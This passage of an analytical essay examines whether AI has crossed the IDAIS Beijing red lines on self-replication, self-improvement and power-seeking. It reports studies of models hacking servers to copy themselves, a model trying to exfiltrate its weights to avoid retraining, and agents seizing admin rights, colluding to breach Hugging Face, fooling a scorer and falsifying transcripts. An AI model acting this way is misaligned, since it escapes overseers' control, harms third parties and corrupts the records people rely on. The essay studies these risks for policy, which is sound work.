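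In a post quoted in Nolan's article, Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the researchers' own software started the agents, the agents had orders to spread, and the target machines required no password. This is a good objection to treating the result as a forecast of what will happen on real devices, but a weaker one to the finding that GLM-5.2 can combine the steps, which the smaller models in the same tests could not do.

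In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested spread over a longer period. They built a computer worm, a harmful program that copies itself from machine to machine, and used an open-weight model to decide how it would attack each one. They let it run for seven days on an isolated network of 33 computers and smaller devices. Over 15 runs, it copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines. The copies formed about five generations on average, and seven at most.

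This is the closest of the published tests to a growing population, but the model did not copy itself unaided. The researchers wrote elaborate software to guide it and planted common security weaknesses on the machines. Some copies were also incomplete, because devices without suitable chips ran the worm's software but relied on a model running on another infected machine. Under the narrow definition, those devices did not hold full replicas, though they were still infected.

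Air and colleagues, at the non-profit Palisade Research, ran the most informative comparison between models. In more than 1,000 experiments, they told an agent to break into a server with a deliberate security flaw and set up a working AI model there. The table gives results for the first server. The success rates exclude runs that ended because the model declined the task.

| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working replicas in the remaining runs |
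|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 43 | 6 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0 of 47 (0%) |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 127 | 42 | 0 of 85 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters | 124 | 77 | 9 of 47 (19%) |
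| Qwen3.6, 27 billion parameters | 59 | 11 | 16 of 48 (33%) |

The success rate of Anthropic's models rose from 6% to 81% in nine months. The small Qwen3.6 matched GPT-5.4 while running on a single data-centre chip. The commercial models had to install Qwen instead of copies of themselves, so only the Qwen models copied their own weights.

Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They started Qwen3.6 on a computer in Canada with one instruction and did not intervene again. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy produced one in Finland, and the Finnish copy produced one in India, all in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers then stopped the experiment. In a larger set of controlled runs with Qwen3.5, the success rate fell from 19% for the first copy to 9% for the second and 6% for the third.

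The targets were much easier to attack than well-defended computers, because each had one simple flaw, no protective software and login details stored where a successful attacker would find them. The researchers also told the agent which server to attack. They think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding computers that are powerful enough to run the model, connected to the internet and open to attack. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, while a typical company takes about ten days to notice an intrusion, according to a security report they cite. If vulnerable machines were plentiful, a copy would have time for hundreds of attempts before being noticed, so growth in the number of copies may depend mostly on how many such machines there are.

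The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, was more cautious about cyberattacks, which overlap with replication. TechInformed quotes its finding that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" without human help. Agents lost track of what they had done, issued irrelevant commands and failed to recover from simple errors. This finding is now partly out of date, because in the later experiments Opus 4.6 usually completed a multi-stage attack on an easy target, although GPT-5.4 and the Qwen models still failed in most runs.

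### Earlier studies

The claim that AI had crossed the line is older than these results. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two open-weight models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, could create a working copy of themselves, use copying to avoid shutdown, and start a chain of copies. The group described its next paper, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), as the first test of the complete task, whereas earlier studies had tested separate skills.

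Critics replied that copying files a system already has is the easy part of replication. The Fudan systems started with their own weights and direct access to the copy's destination. They did not have to steal the weights, take over someone else's computer or stay hidden from its owner. The task was mostly writing code and running commands, which language models do well. In the 2025 paper, a model with only 32 billion parameters succeeded 70% of the time.

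The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench included harder tasks but tested them only separately. As Air and colleagues summarise it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored more than 50% on 15 of 20 groups of tasks, where the score is the chance of at least one success in ten attempts. This is a generous measure, since a system that succeeds on only 7% of single attempts will succeed at least once in ten about half the time. RepliBench therefore showed that AI could sometimes do many of the harder steps, but not that it could complete them in sequence, as the systems in the Fudan group's study had done with easier ones. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* nonetheless reports that success on its replication tests rose rapidly, from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

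In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed studies of systems available up to mid-2025. They rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative", the weakest label in their scheme, because the 2025 Fudan paper and RepliBench had conflicting findings. The label describes the quality of the evidence, not the likelihood of replication. More generous scoring would have raised the rating to "weakly plausible". The review does not cover the 2026 experiments, which partly address its concern by testing hacking and copying together.

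Uuk and colleagues also point out that researchers cannot responsibly test the most dangerous abilities under fully realistic conditions, a limit that better tests may never remove. For example, nobody should release a self-copying system on the internet to see whether it survives.

METR analysed that later stage in 2024, asking what would happen if agents acquired resources, copied themselves and evaded shutdown. According to PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, an automated summary, METR concluded that authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down hidden groups of such agents. It nevertheless gave low priority to a separate threshold for replication and concentrated on more general abilities, such as adapting to new circumstances. An agent that can adapt might well be dangerous before it learns to copy itself, so a replication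 test alone could detect the danger too late.

### Copying without an order

In the replication experiments of May, June and October 2026, researchers told the systems to spread. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reported that outside experts made this point about the Palisade study. The experiments therefore measure whether AI systems can replicate, and show little about whether they would try to without being told. The UK AI Security Institute found no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously in its tests up to 2025.

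However, models under pressure can try to copy themselves. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Given an opportunity, the model then tried to copy its weights out in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. The researchers designed this artificial situation to provoke such attempts, so the results are poor evidence of how often agents would make them in normal use. The experiment does provide good evidence that agents' conduct can change sharply with what they believe about their situation.

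In August 2026, SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* described a more recent case, an Anthropic experiment with three Claude agents. Each ran on its own virtual machine and had to rewrite the same shared program in a different programming language, so their goals conflicted. The agents ended up using self-replicating malware against one another. The malware contained no copy of Claude, so the Beijing clause does not cover it, but the agents had turned to self-replicating software to finish an ordinary programming task. Anthropic designed the experiment to reflect behaviour it had already seen in real use.

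### Whether the line has been crossed

Qwen3.6 has crossed the Beijing line on capability, if the line is read literally. After a single instruction, it copied itself through three further computers without human help. The clause concerns what a system is able to do, so the line is crossed even if the instruction counts as a form of human approval. The copying did not depend on who gave the order, and another program could have sent the same words.

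The objection that researchers made the task easy is stronger. It supports a narrower line, which a system would cross once it could keep a growing number of copies running on other people's defended computers. As of early December 2026, none of these studies shows a system doing that. Regulators could define a capability threshold in those terms, but they would have to set it well below the danger they feared, because nobody can safely test for the danger itself.

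A red line on conduct still offers considerable protection, because a rule against unauthorised copying can be enforced even after a breach. Each new copy is a new violation that somebody can investigate and stop. A limit on capability cannot be restored once an open-weight model has exceeded it, since a published model's abilities cannot be withdrawn. The copying rule would be most effective for the largest commercial models, which, as Nolan notes, have to run in data centres, where their developers can monitor them and shut them down. The rule could require developers to watch for unapproved copies, report them and prove that they can remove them.

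The same rule restricts small open-weight models much less. Users can remove any training that makes these models refuse, and after a worm that runs on one has spread, there may be nobody able to give it orders. Someone who deliberately releases such a worm has broken a rule on human conduct, and the police can pursue that person, but the copies will keep running until the owners of the infected machines find and delete them.

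## Self-improvement: why automated AI research strains the line

The IDAIS Beijing clause on copying also requires human approval and assistance for self-improvement, which includes building a new AI system of similar or greater ability. Self-improvement usually takes this form, because a model seldom rewrites its own weights and more often helps to build the next model. Hardly anybody wants AI to copy itself onto strangers' computers, but AI companies spend heavily on using AI to improve AI, so this part of the clause restricts something they do deliberately.

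### Who decides what

AI can contribute to AI research in three ways, which leave people with very different amounts to decide.

In AI-assisted research, people use AI as a tool. For example, an engineer asks a coding agent to make a training program run faster, reads the new code and decides whether to use it. This is already common. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported in 2026 that AI generated half of Google's new code.

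In delegated research, a person sets an aim and AI agents do the work. Suppose a research manager gives a group of agents a thousand chips and three weeks to find a cheaper way to train the company's next model. The agents think up several hundred experiments, run them, discard most of the results and write a summary. The manager reads it and approves the best method.

In a closed loop, AI agents choose what to work on, train and test a successor, and hand the research over to it, with no person deciding anything. The successor then does the same.

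The clause forbids a closed loop in which AI improves itself without human assistance, even if someone approved starting it. It permits AI-assisted research, at least while the tools still need the engineers. Since the clause limits what a system is *able* to do, a model that could build its own successor unaided would cross the line even if engineers only ever used it to fix bugs.

Delegated research is harder to classify. The manager approved the aim, the budget and the result, but none of the experiments. Whether she assisted depends on what counts as assistance. If supplying resources such as chips is enough, the closed loop also has human assistance, because somebody pays for its electricity. If assistance means doing part of the research, she gave none, and her agents crossed the red line.

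The clause does not rule out blanket approval. A chief executive could sign a statement approving all future improvements to the company's models, and that approval would be both explicit and human. But it would cover systems that did not yet exist, so she could not know what they would be able to do.

Requiring human approval for every step has the opposite problem. In February, the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicted that within a year or two, each leading American lab's effective workforce would grow from a few thousand to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them AI. That is roughly 100 agents per employee. If each agent made ten choices a day that needed approval, an employee would have less than half a minute for each choice and would probably soon approve everything.

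A more workable rule would require approval each time a new model starts doing research on its successor. That might happen a few times a year, and the approver could review that model's test results and set an end date for the approval. The company should probably not make the final decision. In Venice, IDAIS wanted developers to satisfy their national authorities about the systems "they develop or deploy", which would include a model used only inside the company.

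### METR's measurements at Anthropic

The best public evidence on how much AI already speeds up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

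METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. Since October 2025, the index has risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

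Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models or because Anthropic tunes its models less to the tests. All these estimates are above 1, so some acceleration looks fairly certain, but its size is much less so. METR would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or near 3.

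METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it, although factors other than AI probably played a larger role in late 2025. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts METR's figures into a speed-up of about 1.7 times from AI alone. Adding 80% of the extra 0.9 to a baseline of 1 gives much the same answer.

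Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the full case is stronger than the part METR was free to make public. He may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. The redactions matter most for the finding that nothing obvious would stop research from accelerating further over the next year, because they cover the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

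### Anthropic's own threshold

On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI dramatically accelerating AI research. It made the announcement in an amended S-1, the document a company files with the US financial regulator before selling shares to the public.

Anthropic's voluntary safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), sets out two ways to meet the threshold. The company's models could become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Or Anthropic could "observe or expect" AI progress at twice the rate it would have had without significant help from AI, provided that automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase and the trend looks likely to lead to further acceleration.

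The policy defines a doubled rate as two years' progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year a developer uses 3 times as much computing power and its algorithms become 3 times as efficient, for a combined gain of

3 × 3 = 9.

Two such years give

9 × 9 = 81,

so a developer progressing at double speed would gain 81-fold in a single year, while a merely doubled gain would be 18-fold. Making researchers twice as productive would not necessarily have this effect, as the policy points out.

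Anthropic's view of whether it had met the threshold changed within a few weeks. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the filing. On 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a large acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened to it before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, basing this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had seen current models do. The day before, in the documentation for its new Mythos 5.2 model, it had written that it did not think that model met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

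Some people outside the company think it crossed the threshold earlier. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models of mid-July had already crossed it, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. Zinner reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the figures in Anthropic's private report, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the company had not yet crossed the line. Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) concluded from the public version of METR's assessment that the company had crossed it. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity and had not seen the redacted evidence.

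Anthropic's decision to count expected progress has a clear advantage, because test scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it has happened. But a forecast is even harder to check than a measurement. Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected, and the forecasts that METR saw are redacted.

Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. It plans to log its AI development comprehensively and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by staff or models, to attempt ambitious security projects, and to publish risk reports that outsiders review. The IT之家 article *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) reports that Anthropic was also considering a change to its policy to keep the development of its most advanced models under human control. That would come close to banning the closed loop. But the company admitted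 that it had missed an earlier acceleration, which points to a problem with any rule that relies on human approval, because people cannot approve or refuse a change they have not noticed.

### Drexler's services and the clause

Drexler's proposal for a world of AI services depends on automated AI research. In a 2018 talk, he predicted "recursive improvement where an AI technology base is being advanced at AI speed", and in his 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute he called this a "technology-centered model of recursive improvement".

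Suppose a company wants a better Portuguese translator. One service gathers texts, a second designs the training, a third carries it out and a fourth tests the result. None could build the translator alone, so none crosses the Beijing line. But together they have created a more capable AI system than the old translator. If "AI system" in the clause means each service, a developer could comply by splitting a closed loop into twenty services. If it means the whole collection, the clause forbids the ability to develop new services, which is what makes Drexler's services comprehensive.

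Drexler would probably not regard the collection as a single system in the relevant sense, because it has no goal of its own. But his later post *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* makes the boundary harder to draw. He writes that coordinating the tools is a task too, and that "nothing hinges on the generality of any tool". An AI service could therefore do the coordinating, and relaxing every bottleneck in research at once "would mean a revolution". If that service also chose the next project, the tools would form a closed loop, even though each did a bounded job.

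A loose reading of the clause avoids this conflict but restricts almost nothing. If general approval from management and a supply of chips are enough to satisfy it, nearly everything laboratories do now is allowed. People were still running the research during the acceleration that METR measured, since Anthropic does not consider even Mythos 5.2 close to replacing its research staff.

One way to reconcile Drexler's services with the clause is to let them design a new model and prepare its training, but lock the chips until an authorised person releases them. The collection of services would then be *unable* to create a successor without human approval and assistance, as the clause requires. This is compatible with Drexler's talk, in which developers "pounce on" each advance and work it into new services. Research would be slower, because it would stop whenever that person was asleep or wanted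 more evidence.

### Arguments over a limit

The main reason to limit recursive self-improvement is to give institutions time, as the civil-society statement of September 2026 argued and Türk's appeal to companies implied. If AI progresses at twice its former rate, a law that takes two years to pass will arrive after as much change as four years used to bring. Companies face the same difficulty. The IT之家 article quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that its models could improve faster than it can develop and test safeguards for them. Anthropic's policy adds that automated AI research alone could very quickly bring on every other danger the policy lists, including new biological weapons.

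Some researchers think there is little time left. Lifland and colleagues, forecasters at the AI Futures Project, expect AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

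In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) disputes the step from automated research to superintelligence in every domain. METR's evidence leaves room for this doubt because it mostly concerns tasks with clear answers. That is a reason to distrust the shortest forecasts, but it does less to answer the argument about time, which depends only on a faster pace, not on superintelligence. Opponents of a limit can also say that slower research delays benefits such as new medicines, and supporters have to accept that delay.

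A limit is also hard to define. Lorica asks what should count as AI-driven self-improvement, and METR's work shows that even a numerical answer would not settle much. Anthropic's threshold is a factor of 2, while METR's estimates run from 1.1 to 2.9, and people with the same private data disagreed about July. Supporters can reply that, instead of measuring the pace of progress, a regulator could check who released the chips for a training run, or use the earlier and easier-to-measure thresholds that Anthropic's own policy suggests might be sensible.

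A ban on all use of AI in AI research would stop useful work along with the dangerous kind. Anthropic wants AI to search the logs of its own research for signs of sabotage, and developers routinely use one model to test or train another. Forbidding only the closed loop, in which people no longer make the decisions, would allow this work but give up much of the limit's purpose. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI automated it fully. If institutions need time, a rule that applies only to the closed loop would therefore take effect too late.

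Companies most often object that their rivals may not follow. Anthropic's earlier policy promised a pause if its models' abilities far outran its safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped the promise, partly because an executive saw no sense in acting alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Competitive pressure has since grown. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), reads the company's filing as treating recursive self-improvement as the core of its business plan and warning that the company will lose to its rivals without it.

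This is a good reason for one company not to stop alone, but it also supports a limit that binds all companies. Some commitments in Anthropic's policy apply only where the company can be confident that its competitors are doing the same. It would need that confidence about developers in China too. Brakel therefore wants governments to invest in hardware that could verify a future agreement involving China and the United States.

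## Power-seeking: what counts as undue power and what AI agents have done

The Beijing clause on power-seeking, the shortest of the five, reads "No AI system should take actions to unduly increase its power and influence." To do anything useful, an AI agent needs some power, such as a login, a budget or permission to send email. Applying the clause therefore requires deciding how much power is too much, but IDAIS defined neither "power" nor "unduly".

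### What the words cover

Researchers often treat power as the ability to achieve many different goals. Money, access to computers, extra copies of the system and persuasion all count as power in this sense, because each helps with almost any goal. Bank balances and permissions are recorded, and an inspector can count copies if she can find them. Persuasion is the hardest to measure, because a system that talks a manager into doubling its budget has used only words, and the manager had every right to agree.

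"Unduly" has to be judged against a baseline. The most practical one is what the people in charge have allowed, because an inspector can compare an agent's permissions with what it actually used. What the task requires is a weaker baseline because a hard enough task can seem to require almost anything, and the resulting harm isn't known until it is too late. But owners can allow too much. If a company gave an agent access to all its bank accounts and servers, nothing the agent did with them would be undue by that standard. Regulators would need a limit that owners cannot waive.

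IDAIS left it to national authorities to judge developers' proofs, but later summaries changed what developers would have to prove. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, which sets out the group's Venice proposals, describes the Beijing lines as prohibiting developing systems that "can" seek power, and *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* uses the same wording. The original wording is more workable because it limits actions, whereas nearly every competent agent would cross a limit on abilities.

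The original is also ambiguous, because "take actions to" suggests that the system must be aiming at power. Read that way, the clause covers a failed attempt to gain power but not an agent that gains a lot of access by accident.

### Why goal-directed systems might seek power

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that advanced systems with almost any goal would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers prevented it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), arguing that very different final goals lead to the same instrumental goals, which a system pursues only because they help it achieve something else. An agent looking for a cure for malaria and one looking for cheap flights would both do better with more computing power and would both fail if switched off halfway, even if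 neither valued power or survival for its own sake.

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), Alexander Turner and colleagues formalized part of this argument using a Markov decision process, a standard model of a simplified world with a fixed number of states in which each action leads from one state to another. A reward function assigns a value to each state. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects the most reward over time, with later rewards usually counting for less. Turner and colleagues asked which actions would be optimal for most of the reward functions an agent might have.

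A small case shows the idea. Suppose an agent can either accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or carry on, which lets it pick any one of *n* other outcomes. Give every outcome a random value, independent of the others and from the same continuous distribution, and let the agent take the best. Each of the *n* + 1 outcomes is equally likely to have the highest value, so shutdown is best with probability 1/(*n* + 1). Avoiding shutdown is therefore optimal with probability

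1 − 1/(*n* + 1) = *n*/(*n* + 1).

That is 2/3 when *n* is 2 and 9/10 when *n* is 9. The example doesn't assume that the agent dislikes shutdown, only that shutdown is one possibility against several others.

Turner and colleagues also measure the power a state gives an agent, roughly as how well the agent could do from there on average across the possible reward functions. If the values in the small case are spread evenly between 0 and 1, shutdown is worth 1/2 on average, the best of two outcomes 2/3, and the best of nine 9/10. An agent that keeps running therefore has more power in this sense than one that shuts down, and each extra option adds to it.

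The general theorem says that if one action lets an agent reach every state another action does, or an equivalent set, plus additional states, it is the better choice for most reward functions. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (2021) stresses that this holds for most goals and guarantees nothing about any particular agent. Even if an agent has nine ways to carry on, shutdown is the best choice for one goal in ten.

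The main objection is that real AI systems need not be optimal planners. Developers don't choose goals at random, either, and they can train a system to stop when told. Turner accepts the first point. His doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), predicts power-seeking only "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function" from their training. A language model may instead have picked up a mixture of habits. Suppose that a system weighs up all ten outcomes one time in five and otherwise stops out of habit when someone tells it to. Its chance of avoiding shutdown would be

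0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18,

compared with 0.9 for the optimal planner. Bad habits could of course push the figure the other way.

Turner and Prasad Tadepalli partly answered the objection in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). Their result covers any decision-maker that can be steered towards different outcomes by changing a setting, such as the reward used in training, even if it does not plan optimally. Modern training methods seem to fit this description fairly well. But the result still concerns most settings, so a developer cannot use it to determine whether the particular setting it has chosen leads to power-seeking.

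The 2019 theorem also gives little indication of how far a system would go. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that it does not support what the paper calls "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit". The theorem does not distinguish an agent that stays on for another minute from one that takes over a power grid, since both are keeping their options open. The mathematics gives good reason to look for power-seeking in real systems, but only observation can show how strong it is.

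### Three hard cases

**Extra credentials.** In an August 2026 technical report, OpenAI described a real example from training. An agent had to set the time on a post on a test social media site, but the tools it was given could not do that. The agent gave itself full administrator rights on its machine and changed the time, and the training process rewarded it.

It makes more sense to decide whether an agent has broken the rule by asking whether it had permission to take the extra power, not whether it took the power only to finish its job. Omohundro and Bostrom argue that AI systems would seek power precisely because it helps them finish their jobs, so excusing an agent for that reason would allow nearly everything the clause is meant to stop. The amount of power, and how long the agent keeps it, should decide how serious the breach is. Taking administrator rights on a single test machine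 is minor, while taking a stranger's password is more serious, especially if the agent keeps it for later.

If a trading system turns its owner's 10 million euros into 40 million, the owner becomes richer and perhaps more influential. But the clause concerns the system's own power, which has not grown if the owner can still withdraw the money and switch the system off. The system would clearly cross the line if it moved some of the money to an account the owner could not reach.

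The clause does not clearly apply to a slower change. Pleased with the results, the owner might raise the system's limits every year and stop reading its reports, until nobody at the firm could take over the trading. The system would then have a lot of influence, but it would have gained it only by trading well, and the owner would have approved every step. The clause also does not restrict the power that people gain by using AI.

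Suppose an operator tells an agent to stop, and the agent takes four more minutes to finish a database update because stopping halfway would corrupt customer records. It tells the operator about the delay. Another agent reports that it has stopped but keeps running. The second agent is doing what the small case with *n* outcomes predicts, yet the clause may not cover it if read literally, because the clause forbids *increasing* power and this agent is only keeping the power it has. The Global Call's example about switching systems off immediately would cover both agents, including the helpful one. A better rule would let operators set a short grace period in advance and treat any longer or hidden delay as a breach.

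### Telling the causes apart

An agent may gain unauthorized access because it misunderstands its permissions (error), refuses to give up on its task (over-persistence), or deliberately gathers access because access is useful in general (power-seeking). All three can break a rule based on permission, but they call for different remedies. Clearer instructions might fix an error, while deliberate power-seeking might be a reason not to run the system at all. The table lists evidence that would help tell them apart.

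| Evidence | Error | Over-persistence | Deliberate power-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's written reasoning beforehand | Treats the action as allowed | Notices the limit but puts the task first | Considers what else the access could be good for |
| Its behaviour when the task is easy | Same mistake if the instructions are just as unclear | Seldom exceeds its permissions | Still collects access |
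| Its behaviour once the task is over | Leaves the access unused | Leaves the access unused | Keeps the access or extends it |

None of this evidence is conclusive. An agent's written reasoning (its chain of thought) can be incomplete, and the agent may have no chance to show what it would do after its task.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that roughly 1,200 agents that should have worked separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. An early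 press account, *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026), had described a single agent.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can exploit weaknesses in software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

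The agents soon had a way to produce the expected answers without solving the tasks, but they believed the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them. Wijk and colleagues concluded that most of the effort, including the attack on Hugging Face, went into finding out how the scorer worked so that the agents could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, and the attack did not improve their scores.

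By the end, agents had run their own code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained some private data and login details. They had also gained administrator access to a group of OpenAI's research computers. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking the company. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had earlier missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

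Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, and a few refused to take part for that reason, so error does not explain the breach. Over-persistence explains how it started, since the trouble was heavily concentrated among tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI also found that agents could become more likely to join in as their tasks got harder and they reasoned for longer. Its report calls the breach "an outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, long runs and the influence of other agents.

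But over-persistence does not explain everything that followed. OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access, information and login details that might be useful to the group. Some risked failing their own task to run experiments that would help the others. This behavior is close to what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. It also shows that power-seeking does not require optimal planning, since the agents attacked another company for days without improving their scores.

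The agents' behavior is probably best described as over-persistence that turned into power-seeking. A stronger test would be to give the same model solvable tasks and the same means of communication, and see whether it still gathered access. The July records cannot show whether the agents would have kept their access after finishing, because many runs, including those of the attack's main coordinators, ended while the group was still working.

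The breach also exposes a gap in the Beijing clause, which refers to a single system and "its" power. Many of these agents gained little for themselves, but the group gained a lot, and inspectors who applied such a rule to one agent at a time could miss most of that gain.

*The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) gives the personal view of one of the investigators. Compared with the cheating known six months earlier, she writes, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way" to AI systems taking over, starting with the company that runs them. She thinks another jump of that size in scale, cooperation and deceptiveness could lead agents to set up and maintain a hidden operation inside an AI company. One reader suggested a simpler explanation, that the system may just have been trying very hard to complete its task. That fits the beginning of the attack better than it fits the agents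 that gave up their own tasks. It is also only mildly reassuring, because an agent that is trying too hard can do a lot of damage with administrator access.

### Agents that altered their own records

Some of the agents also tried to change the record of what they had done. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents they studied showed clear interest in doing so. About 7% of the transcripts contained false entries, which showed one command when the agent had run another. All the false entries they found were small in scale.

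The agents' written reasoning showed that they wanted to fool the automated scorer, and the investigators saw no case of an agent trying to deceive a person. The agents meant to cheat on a test, but the effect comes closer to power-seeking because the people overseeing an agent may rely on the same transcripts. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its own graders and monitors see. The investigators say that some of the transcripts OpenAI gave them were altered. Both statements may be true if the company keeps more than one record, but an outsider cannot confirm that.

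### The Medicare portal and other cases

In September the Australian government revealed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent reached both public and non-public files. The break-in happened in June, and officials said the agent had been working on a health research task (*OpenAI agent hacks government health portal*, Health Tech World, 2026).

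OpenAI took months to disclose the breach. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) describes officials as furious about the delay. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, raised the case in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) adds that the agent may have compromised three other government systems.

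The most likely explanation is that the agent was too persistent, since an agent looking for health statistics has an obvious use for more of them. It may also have failed to recognise that some of the files were private. Nothing public suggests that it wanted access for any wider purpose, but there is little public evidence. Its written reasoning would show whether it noticed the limit. It would also help to know whether the non-public files were relevant to its research, whether it kept any means of getting back in, and what it was doing in the other three systems, if it entered them. If those systems had nothing to do with health, the harmless explanations would be much less likely.

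Fortune (2026) reports another case from the summer, in which an AI system targeted users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The UK AI Security Institute said it was the first time it had seen risks of autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world "without specific prompting". That rules out the possibility that somebody told the system to do it, but leaves open whether the system was seeking power or pursuing a task too hard. In the same article, the researcher Kate Crawford complains of a "shell game" over responsibility, in which the designer, the company using the system and the end user can each blame the others. The Beijing clause forbids conduct by AI systems without naming a person who must answer for it, so it does not settle who is responsible.

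The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has counted 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. The incidents involve more than one company and more than one test. It is unclear how common such behaviour is, because nobody has published how many tasks agents completed without trouble. Faking a result is also not in itself power-seeking. To establish causes, METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and study their training data. Most of the evidence in the table above would require such access.

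### Sceptical readings

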